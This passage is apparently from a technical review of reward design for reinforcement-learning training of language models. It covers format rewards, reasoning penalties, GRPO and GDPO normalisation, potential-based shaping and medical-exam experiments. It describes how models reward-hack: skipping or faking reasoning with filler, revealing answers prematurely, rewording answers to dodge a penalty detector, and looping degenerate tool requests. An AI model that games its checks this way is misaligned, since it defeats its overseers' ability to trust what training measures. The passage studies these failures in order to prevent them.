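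$$-(a-b)\,P(\text{correct})\,\nabla D(q_{\text{correct}}\,\|\,\pi)\;-\;(b-c)\,P(\text{format})\,\nabla D(q_{\text{format}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. (The last line of the printed derivation omits the minus signs, although the paper's matching equation for a two-level reward has one.) Each training step therefore moves the model towards a blend of reasoning that leads to correct answers and reasoning that leads to well-formatted ones. Only the weight on the first kind shrinks as the model's chance of solving the question falls.

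The table shows the share of the blend that comes from correct reasoning when 90% of responses pass the format check. The model solves the hard question 2% of the time and the easy one 80% of the time.

| Levels | Recipe | Correctness to format | Share, hard question | Share, easy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | Illustration | 1 to 1 | 2% | 47% |
| 3, −0.5, −3 | Xie and colleagues | 1.4 to 1 | 3% | 55% |
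| 2, −1.5, −2 | Pang and colleagues | 7 to 1 | 13% | 86% |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | *Magistral* | 9 to 1 | 17% | 89% |
| 1.1, 0.1, 0 | *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* | 10 to 1 | 18% | 90% |

Even when correctness counts ten times as much as format, format dominates the combined reward on the hard question. The paper concludes that a model will tend to hack the reward on questions that are hard to solve but easy to format.

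That conclusion holds only while some responses fail the format check. Once they all pass, $q_{\text{format}}$ is the same as the model's current behaviour, so the second term of the update is zero. The term has an effect only while some ways of reasoning make format failures more likely, as the long derivation did. If a model learns to produce the tags easily, the effect soon disappears, and lasting harm is confined to questions where better reasoning also leads to more format failures.

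According to the paper, making $b$ negative, so that a wrong answer always loses points, does not in itself prevent the problem, because the update depends only on $a-b$ and $b-c$. Levels of 0, −1 and −2 train a model exactly as 1, 0 and −1 do. The −1.5 in Pang and colleagues' recipe weakens the format incentive because it is close to −2, not because it is negative.

The paper's own remedy divides each part of the reward by how often the model earns it:

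$$R^{\ddagger}=\frac{a-b}{P(\text{correct})}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]+\frac{b-c}{P(\text{format})}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{format}]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the response meets the condition in brackets and 0 if not. Training estimates the two probabilities from the rollouts and holds them fixed within each update. The blend then has the same proportions on every question, which are equal for levels of 1, 0 and −1. Dividing by the probability is also equivalent to maximising its logarithm, so an increase from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. In the earlier example, this makes the long derivation win even with equal weights.

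The correction is weakest on hard questions, where it is most needed. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer about 85% of the time, leaving no correctness reward to scale up. If one of the eight is right, the estimated solve rate is 12.5%, and the correct answer gets a correctness reward of 8 instead of the intended 50. The paper's main experiments use weighted supervised fine-tuning, so they do not test this reward.

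The derivation assumes that every correct answer is well formatted and that the format is a property of the answer, such as a box around it, so it does not cover checks on the length or content of the reasoning. It considers only the reasoning tokens and ignores changes to how the model writes its answer. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales the rewards differently in each group.

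### When skipping the reasoning pays

A reasoning penalty changes a different choice, which is whether to reason at all. Suppose that a reasoned response is right and well formatted with probability $q$ and fails the format check with probability $e$. A bare answer is right with probability $g$, always passes the format check and incurs a penalty $d$ for the missing reasoning. The expected rewards are:

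$$\begin{aligned}\text{reason:}&\quad(a-b)\,q+(b-c)(1-e)+c\\\text{skip:}&\quad(a-b)\,g+(b-c)+c-d\end{aligned}$$

Reasoning therefore earns more when:

$$d>(a-b)(g-q)+(b-c)\,e$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward the model loses by reasoning instead of guessing. On the island problem, a bare guess is almost never right, so $g$ is close to 0. If the model solves the problem a quarter of the time by reasoning, then with reward levels of 1, 0 and −1 the right-hand side is $e-0.25$. This is negative as long as reasoning breaks the format less than a quarter of the time, so the model needs no penalty to keep reasoning.

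On questions that test recall, by contrast, writing out steps may add nothing, because a model asked which vitamin prevents scurvy either has the fact stored or does not. Suppose it is right on 60% of such questions with or without reasoning, and 5% of its reasoned responses break the format whether or not the answer is right. Then $q$ is 0.57, and with levels of 1, 0 and −1, reasoning lowers the average reward by 0.08, of which 0.03 comes from lost correct answers and 0.05 from format failures. Without a penalty for skipping the reasoning, training favours skipping it. A penalty of 0.1 reverses this, but the reasoning then depends entirely on the penalty and would fade if the developers removed it.

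A format reward can itself discourage reasoning, because reasoning gives the model more chances to break the format. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) saw this in a model that answers questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. They attribute this to the risk of a malformed request, which earned nothing, whereas a final answer with no reasoning, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward. They dropped the format reward, since a malformed request already ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward.

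He and colleagues also had trouble when they rewarded the requests directly. When every attempt that used a request earned a bonus, whether or not its answer was correct, the model repeated the same simple request in a loop and its reasoning collapsed into meaningless text. Giving the bonus only for correct final answers stopped the collapse, but the model still made illogical requests, such as choosing frames from a different interval than the one it had settled on in its reasoning. They then added a rule-based consistency check that sets the whole reward to zero for such attempts.

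A model can also avoid the penalty with filler, like the placeholder text in *Logic-RL*, and be as accurate as it would be with a bare answer. If the check flags filler with probability $t$ and genuine reasoning with probability $u$, genuine reasoning earns more than filler only when:

$$d\,(t-u)>(a-b)(g-q)+(b-c)\,e$$

If the check misses all filler, $t$ is 0 and no penalty is large enough to make reasoning worthwhile on the recall questions. If the check catches 20% of filler but also flags 5% of genuine reasoning, perhaps because that reasoning is terse, the penalty must exceed 0.53 to outweigh the loss of 0.08. The quality of the check therefore matters more than the size of the penalty. A surface check that placeholder text can pass has a $t$ close to zero.

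These conditions compare behaviours at one moment, but training can improve the reasoning and change which behaviour earns the most reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a control they call a lottery. It rewarded attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so the average reward matched the real checker's at first but did not rise as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below break-even, all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing. Of the nine runs with the real checker, five stayed honest or became honest again, and two were undecided.

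They also tried rewarding honest attempts generously at first and cutting the reward later. On the harder of two logic tasks, preliminary training raised the model's success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The trained model stayed at least 67% honest at a payoff where the untrained one fell to between 4% and 15%. By analogy, a temporary reasoning penalty might keep a model reasoning until its reasoning is accurate enough to earn more reward even without the penalty. That could work on problems like the seven islands, but not on recall questions where reasoning never raises accuracy.

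When the reward for a valid bug report was three times the break-even amount, the incentive to report bugs carried over to correct programs, and two code models ended up calling about half of them buggy. A large reasoning penalty might similarly affect how a model handles questions it already answers well without reasoning, though this experiment did not test that.

### Extra rewards that cannot change the best policy

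Researchers in reinforcement learning have long known that extra rewards can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a cyclist who must move along a short line of positions to a goal worth 100 points, losing 1 point per step. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The cyclist then gains a point on every round trip and does best by never reaching the goal. Deducting 3 points for each step away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the added rewards.

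Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this fix into a general rule, known as potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For a language model, a state is the question plus the text written so far, and a move adds a token or a step of reasoning. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are best, and that any other added reward can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer assumes more about the problem. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) stress in *Calculus on MDPs* that the guarantee holds whatever the rules for moving between states.

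The proof works because the potentials cancel. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the model arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over a response of $N$ steps, the added rewards come to:

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question, so it is the same for every response. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on how the response ends, so it can favour one response over another. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows the danger with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any discount factor above 10/99, the shaped reward is higher for the ending whose original reward is 0. Grześ prevents this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

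An ordinary format penalty breaks this condition. The program deducts $d$ when it finds a fault in the finished response, which is equivalent to giving badly formatted endings a potential of $-d$ and every other state a potential of 0. To satisfy Grześ's condition, the program would have to refund the deduction before the response ended, and then good and bad formatting would earn the same total. Under GRPO with one reward per response, a refunded penalty would have no effect because it would add the same amount to every rollout in a group. It could help only an algorithm that credits individual tokens or steps.

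Giving the bonus only once does not restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the endless accumulation in the cyclist example but can still change which course of action earns the most reward. A bonus for each numbered reasoning step is riskier, because repeated bonuses can favour longer responses.

Even so, a reward without the guarantee is not necessarily harmful. A correct, well-formatted response gets the highest reward with or without a format penalty, so a model that can produce one every time cannot do better by responding differently. By design, the format penalty removes only badly formatted correct answers from the set of best responses, just as a reasoning penalty removes bare correct answers. A shaping term that met the condition could never sustain reasoning on the scurvy question, because the bare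 answer would remain exactly as good as the reasoned one. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with such shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The shaping can therefore help the learner early on, but it does not change which behaviour is best.

Another option is to shrink the extra reward to zero over the course of training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this, but it protects the original objective only because the extra reward is absent for part of the run. The paper's own method, generalized reward matching (GRM), converts almost any added reward into a form that keeps the guarantee. In two small grid worlds, GRM stopped the learner from settling on a worse policy and sometimes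 sped up training.

### Applying the idea to rewards for reasoning steps

The same group later adapted the method to process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding these scores to a correctness reward can favour long, plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. If each good step earns 1 point and a correct answer also earns 1, a wrong solution with ten good steps scores 10, while a correct one with four scores 5.

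With no discounting, their version of GRM subtracts the response's average step score from each step's score. Scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero. Good steps still receive more credit than bad ones, but the response's total credit depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Forbes and colleagues applied this to VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 recorded responses to 5,750 questions, in which every step is labelled 1 or −1. With the unmodified scores, 3.2% of all responses were wrong but had the highest total for their question, and 7.4% were correct and had the highest total, so roughly 30% of the top-scoring responses were wrong. Another 44.8% of all responses were correct but not top-scoring, although many of these presumably scored below a longer correct response rather than a wrong one. An earlier correction called DELTA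 reduced the share that were correct but not top-scoring to 0.6%, but raised the share that were wrong but top-scoring to 13.5%. GRM reduced both to zero.

The zeros follow from the arithmetic, since GRM leaves each response with only its correctness reward. The researchers rescored existing responses without training a model, so the result does not show that GRM improves accuracy or speeds up learning.

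They also adapted a second method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which lets process scores affect the total. It raises the scores of correct responses where necessary and caps those of wrong ones, so that a correct response always scores higher. It too eliminated both errors. However, the cap can be only slightly below the total for a correct response, so a model that solves a question half the time might still score higher on average by giving polished wrong answers than by trying to solve it. The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which the model may be unable to achieve on a hard question.

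## Why the chosen weights often do not decide the outcome

Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times and gets it wrong every time, but four of the responses pass the format check. If the reward for good format is 0.1, four responses get 0.1 and four get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so GRPO gives the well-formatted responses an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the reward for good format is 1 instead, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are still +1 and −1 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

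The weight matters again once the group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose one of the four well-formatted answers is right and earns 1 extra point. With a format reward of 1, the three well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of +0.54 and the four badly formatted ones get −0.90. With a format reward of 0.1, they get −0.21 and −0.50. The lower weight narrows the gap between them from 1.44 to 0.28, whereas in the all-wrong group the gap is 2 at either weight.

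### Small rewards at full strength

A low format weight therefore does little to limit the effect of the format reward on hard questions, where most groups contain no right answer. In those groups, a format reward of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 1. The earlier analysis of three-level rewards left out the division by the standard deviation, so it understates the effect of a small format reward. Mistral's recipe avoids most of the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of a larger batch, which right answers to other questions keep high. A product rule also avoids the problem, because wrong answers get no format reward.

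Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, observed the effect while training a model on geometry problems from Geometry3K. A correct answer earned 0.9 and good format earned 0.1. Groups of responses whose only rewards were 0 and 0.1 kept appearing into the middle and later stages of training. In one example, a response answered 25° and put its boxed answer inside the think block, so it earned 0. Another answered 52.90 and put the box after the block, so it earned 0.1. Both answers were wrong, but GRPO favours the second response. Over the run, the format reward rose quickly and levelled off, while the correctness reward climbed slowly.

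Park and Chang studied how to reuse earlier groups of responses. Their original selection rule counted any positive reward as a success, so it kept groups whose responses differed only in format. It also rejected groups in which every response earned some reward, even if some answers were right and others wrong. When they required a mix of right and wrong answers instead, training scores were mostly higher over the early part of the run, which is the part they compared.

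In a different task, lowering the weight tenfold made no difference. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on text-based household tasks and added a reward for predicting their next observation. Success was rare, so many groups contained only failures. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, and every run collapsed. The agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed at most 1% of the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

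The weight cancels only while the added reward accounts for most of the variation within a group. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once every response passes the format check, GRPO's advantages are the same as those from correctness alone. A format reward is therefore probably less dangerous than Wang's prediction reward, which kept varying as the agent moved between states. The reward from a reasoning-length check could keep varying for longer if many responses fall near the threshold.

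### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

An extra term can also make training discourage a right answer. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses, three right and three wrong. With a plain correctness reward, each right answer has an advantage of 1. A length penalty lowers the rewards of the right answers to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, with the lowest going to the longest, at 4,000 tokens. The mean reward across all six responses is about 0.26, so the longest right answer falls below it and its advantage drops to −0.17. GRPO therefore discourages this right answer, though less strongly than the wrong ones.

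A deduction for bad format can do the same. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ right answers, one of the right answers loses $d$ because of its format. Its advantage is negative when:

$$d>\frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

A deduction can give a correct answer a negative advantage by pulling its reward below the group average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, deducting 0.29 from one right answer is enough in a group of eight with six right answers. With two right answers, it takes about 0.86. Many of the published recipes described earlier deduct at least that much. *GDEPO* (2026) also proves that a composite reward can have this effect. The harm is probably smaller on easy questions, where the other right answers in the group reinforce similar reasoning.

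Li and colleagues compare right answers only with each other. Each right answer gets a positive weight proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is its length reward and $\lambda$ controls how much length matters. Wrong answers enter a separate term. A long right answer therefore receives less reinforcement than a short one, but never a penalty. On GSM8K, their 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its responses by 77% and lost 1.1% in performance, while a rival method shortened responses by 68% and lost 4.3%.

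Li and colleagues note that other rewards could replace length. If $r$ were 1 for good format and 0 for bad, and $\lambda$ were 1, a well-formatted correct answer would count about 2.7 times as much as a badly formatted correct one.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards together before it standardises them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, argue that this order discards information. Their example has two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. The better rollout has met one goal if the totals are 0 and 1, and both goals if they are 0 and 2, but GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 in both cases. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation; the version used in the examples so far would give −1 and +1.) *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that different combinations of rewards with the same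 weighted total get the same advantage.

The proposed remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group before adding them. For reward $k$ and rollout $i$:

$$A_k^{(i)}=\frac{r_k^{(i)}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},\qquad A^{(i)}=\sum_k w_k\,A_k^{(i)}$$

A reward that is the same for the whole group adds zero to the sum. GDPO then standardises the sums across the whole batch so that the advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. In the two-rollout example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.7071, because only one reward differs, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142.

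Some ties remain under GDPO. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, contrary to the paper's claim, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and sum to zero.

GDPO applies the weights after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so they no longer cancel within a group. For the eight wrong answers at the start of this section, a format weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1, and a weight of 1 gives ±1. The batch step rescales every group by the same factor, so the lower weight still reduces the influence of format as long as other groups in the batch contain both right and wrong answers.

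### A format reward in tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with a format reward on tool calling, in which a model must choose functions and fill in their parameters. The format reward is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values match the reference. The team trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. They averaged the trained models' results over five runs.

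| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and format at both model sizes. Liu and colleagues report these averages without their spread, so it is hard to tell whether the smallest difference, 0.6 points in format for the 3B model, is due to chance.

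Without the division by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model did not learn the format at all. A likely reason is that two responses can differ by up to 6 points in correctness but by only 1 in format, and without the division, nothing amplifies the format differences in groups where correctness hardly varies. The amplification that ruined Wang's agents was apparently useful here because it taught the model a layout that the designers wanted.

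The run with 0% correct format was only 0.9 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO, so the benchmark must give credit for tool calls in badly formatted responses. The small gap also suggests that learning the format did little to improve accuracy on this task, although removing the division may have affected accuracy in other ways.

### Lower weights and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues varied the weight on a length reward in competition mathematics, though they did not vary the format weight. The length reward is 1 if a response has at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. It is much easier to obtain than the correctness reward, and models learned to obtain it first. In runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO, but under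 GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

For the weight sweep, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a correctness weight of 1 and length weights from 1 down to 0.25. They also tried conditioning, which pays the length reward only if the answer is right:

$$R=c\,(1+w_\ell\,\ell)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer, $\ell$ is 1 for a response within the limit, and $w_\ell$ is the length weight. GRPO uses the sum shown in the formula, while GDPO standardises the two parts separately. The table gives AIME accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of responses were over the limit.

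| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without conditioning, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of long responses. Even at 0.25, the share stayed below 5%. GRPO's AIME accuracy rose by 3.1 points in total as the weight fell, but the test has only 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 points. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO's accuracy stayed between 67.8% and 68.8% at all four weights.

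Conditioning had a larger effect. With a weight of 1, it raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training, but 12.3% of responses ran over the limit, up from 0.2%. Conditioning works by removing the problem in the opening example. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is 0, so a short answer has no advantage over a long one. Length is still the only difference when every answer is right, and GRPO still cancels its weight.

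Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO could not use the looser length constraint to improve accuracy meaningfully. This is true at a weight of 1, where GRPO's average over five benchmarks is 68.3% with or without conditioning, but not at lower weights. At 0.25, conditioning raised GRPO's average from 68.8% to 70.6% and GDPO's from 69.3% to 71.2%, gains of nearly 2 points, while switching from GRPO to GDPO added about half a point. Some of the gain from conditioning may come from allowing longer reasoning, since far more responses ran over the limit.

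### How much of this applies to format

The arithmetic applies to any reward, so lowering a format weight may change as little as lowering a length weight did. A format reward is less likely to reduce accuracy, though, because a model that has learned to close its tags can reason as before, whereas a length limit restricts the reasoning for as long as the model stays within it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GDPO on correctness and length, and again with an added reward for think and answer tags. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 26.4% without the format reward and 26.9% with it. They ran each version once, so the half-point gain could be chance, but there is no sign of a drop like the one the length reward caused on AIME.

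When long reasoning causes format failures, as in the earlier example of the long derivation, the format term behaves more like a length term, so the results for length are a better guide.

Conditioning also works differently for format. With a strict extractor, every answer counted as right is already well formatted, so a format bonus for right answers only makes the correctness reward larger. With a lenient extractor, the bonus rewards well-formatted right answers more than badly formatted ones. But, like a product rule, it does not reward good formatting on questions the model cannot solve. This could slow early learning for a model like the 1.5B one in the tool-calling test, which began with only 4.7% of its responses in the correct format.

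If the bonus for showing reasoning were given only for right answers, a right answer would get a higher reward when it came with a derivation, and padding a wrong answer would add nothing. Padding a lucky guess would still increase the reward unless the check could distinguish filler from reasoning.

### Later comparisons with GDPO

Several papers from 2026 find that GDPO does better than GRPO. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images, with rewards that included correctness and format, and found that GDPO was 2% more accurate on average (*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026). *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a format reward with signals such as the model's own certainty. When the rewards were normalised separately, accuracy on GSM8K reached 73.0% and held up through training. When they were added first, accuracy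 peaked early and drifted down, which the paper attributes to the higher-variance reward dominating the sum.

The difference was larger in another experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness and a stricter length reward that began to fall at 1,024 tokens. Accuracy averaged 42.6% with GDPO and 33.2% with GRPO over two or three runs per method. The model had scored 47.8% before this training, so GDPO prevented only part of the accuracy loss from the length reward.

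Results in programming are less favourable to GDPO and are evidence against a consistent gain. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes on seven rewards, including a format reward with a weight of 0.05. At 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by 0.2 points or less between GRPO and GDPO. At 7 billion, GDPO reached 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%.

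CorrGRPO, the alternative that Hu and colleagues propose, had higher average accuracy than both at every model size, reaching 51.5% with the largest. It keeps GRPO's summed reward but divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards instead of the standard deviation of the sum. If format is the only reward that varies in a group, that number is 1, so the format weight does not cancel. For the eight wrong answers, a weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.05 and a weight of 1 gives ±0.5.

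GDPO can also rank a response with a worse answer higher because its format is better, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose four of eight responses have the right answer, and one of those four is the only response that fails the format check. With equal weights, GRPO gives this response −0.77, the same as the wrong answers. Under GDPO, its correctness contributes +1 but its format contributes −2.65, because GDPO penalises a format failure more heavily the rarer such failures are in the group. Its total is −1.65, below the −0.62 of the well-formatted wrong answers.

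Wang and colleagues address this by lowering the weight of any reward that the model already earns most of the time:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average for reward $k$, as a share of the range from the lowest to the highest possible value, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. If the eight responses above were the whole batch and $\gamma$ were 1, the weights would be 0.125 for format and 0.5 for correctness. The badly formatted right answer would then get +0.17 and the wrong answers −0.45, before the final rescaling. In the experiment with the stricter length reward, this method averaged 49.9%, slightly above the untrained model. Its responses were longer than GDPO's, at 856 tokens compared with 487.

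*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces each reward with its rank in the group instead of standardising it, because when most responses tie, one outlier can shift the mean and give all the others a negative advantage. For a pass/fail reward in a group of eight, ranking puts passes and failures 8/7 apart however few failures there are. With equal weights, the badly formatted right answer would again tie with the wrong ones, so the format weight would still need to be lower than the correctness weight.

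Other critics doubt that normalisation is the right thing to change. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and leaves the conflicts between them unresolved. *What Broke & Why* reports that normalising each reward separately failed in its runs with a search agent.

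## Direct tests on medical exam questions

Two papers from 2025 trained small models on medical licensing questions and tried to stop them from answering without reasoning first. Neither used GRPO, so the weights in their rewards do not cancel within a group of responses.

### How the hacks appeared in Med-RLVR

In *Med-RLVR*, a Microsoft Research study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 questions from MedQA-USMLE, a collection drawn from US medical board exams. They started from the base model and gave it no example responses to imitate. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a separate network to estimate the baseline. A response earns −1 if it lacks a valid think block and answer block, 0 if the format is valid but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the format is valid and the answer is correct.

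On MedQA test questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as a version fine-tuned on the correct answers alone. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark neither version had trained on, it scored about 8 percentage points higher. The fine-tuned version answered without reasoning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning.

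Zhang and colleagues divide the training run into six stages:

| Stage | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short, unstructured responses that ignored the format |
| 2 | The right tags, with very wordy reasoning |
| 3 | The right tags, with concise reasoning |
| 4 | The answer straight away in the think block, with little reasoning |
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning before the think block |
| 6 | Concise reasoning inside the think block again, with some hacking left |

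One example question from stage 4 describes a man with itchy, watery eyes. The model's think block contains one sentence, which names ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment, and its answer block contains the letter B. This is premature answer revelation, in which the model states the answer in the think block without working towards it. The model could also announce the correct option at the start of the block and then justify it.

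In an example from stage 5, the model discusses the possible causes of a woman's abdominal pain before it opens the think block, and puts only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" inside it. Zhang and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it is closer to a format failure, because the model did reason before answering. Their rule gives −1 to any invalid format, so the format checker apparently accepted text before the think block. Mistral's rule that a response must start with the opening think tag would have rejected it.

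Zhang and colleagues suggest that stage 4 may occur only with multiple-choice questions, because the listed options leave few possible answers. Written reasoning may also do little to improve answers to medical questions. *GMAI-VL-R1* (2025), a report on a model for medical images, found that reasoning raised the score from 54.67% to 57.73% on one benchmark compared with answering directly, but lowered it from 45.07% to 43.14% on another, partly because some responses became so long or repetitive that they never reached an answer. When reasoning adds little, a bare answer can earn a higher reward, as in the scurvy example.

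The Microsoft team tried to penalise early answers, but the model still gave them in different wording. They give no figures for this attempt. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model, and suspected that a more capable base model, or one already fine-tuned on examples, might be less prone to the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising wrong answers, which slightly lowered performance and made the model reveal the answer early more often. Direct answers may have been slightly more accurate than reasoned ones at that point, in which case a wider gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers would have favoured them. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not compare the two accuracies.

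### A detector for leaked answers

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, set out to fix both behaviours with separate penalties. Bin Tarek and Beheshti presented the work at an ACM conference on bioinformatics and health informatics in October 2025. With their chosen weights, the reward is:

$$R_{\text{total}}=1.0\,R_{\text{binary}}-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

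The first term, $R_{\text{binary}}$, is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula does not define a value for a right answer in the wrong format.

$P_{\text{answer}}$ penalises premature answer revelation. It relies on a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti wrote a list of leak phrases, such as "the correct answer is" and "the solution is B". The program embeds each phrase, embeds the whole think block, and finds the highest cosine similarity between the block and any phrase:

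$$S=\max_i\,\cos\bigl(E(\text{think block}),\,E(\text{leak phrase}_i)\bigr),\qquad P_{\text{answer}}=\begin{cases}S & S>\tau_{\text{answer}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is the embedding and $\tau_{\text{answer}}$ is a threshold. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed amount $\lambda_s$ that applies when the text before the think block exceeds a word limit. The paper doesn't give the size of $\lambda_s$.

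Comparing meanings should make the detector harder to evade than a search for exact phrases, since the model in *Med-RLVR* avoided its penalty by rewording. But the detector does not account for where in the block the answer appears. A careful derivation may end with "we can conclude the answer is B", which closely matches one of the listed phrases, while a block that opens with the answer may score low because most of its text is justification.

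The similarity also depends on the topic of the block. A sentence about ketotifen eye drops reveals the answer without resembling a general phrase such as "the choice is", so its similarity could fall below the threshold.

Leaving the think block empty is the most obvious way to skip reasoning, and it may escape both penalties because an empty block contains no leak phrase and has no excess text in front of it. Unless the format check rejects empty blocks, a correct answer after one earns the full reward of 1. A minimum length, such as the 100 characters that Wu and colleagues require, would at least rule out this case.

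### What a leaked answer still earns

If the binary reward for a right answer is 1, a right answer that the detector catches as leaked earns a total of $1-0.5S$. With a threshold of 0.5, this total ranges from just under 0.75 for a weak match to 0.5 for a perfect one, which is still higher than the 0 earned by a properly reasoned wrong answer.

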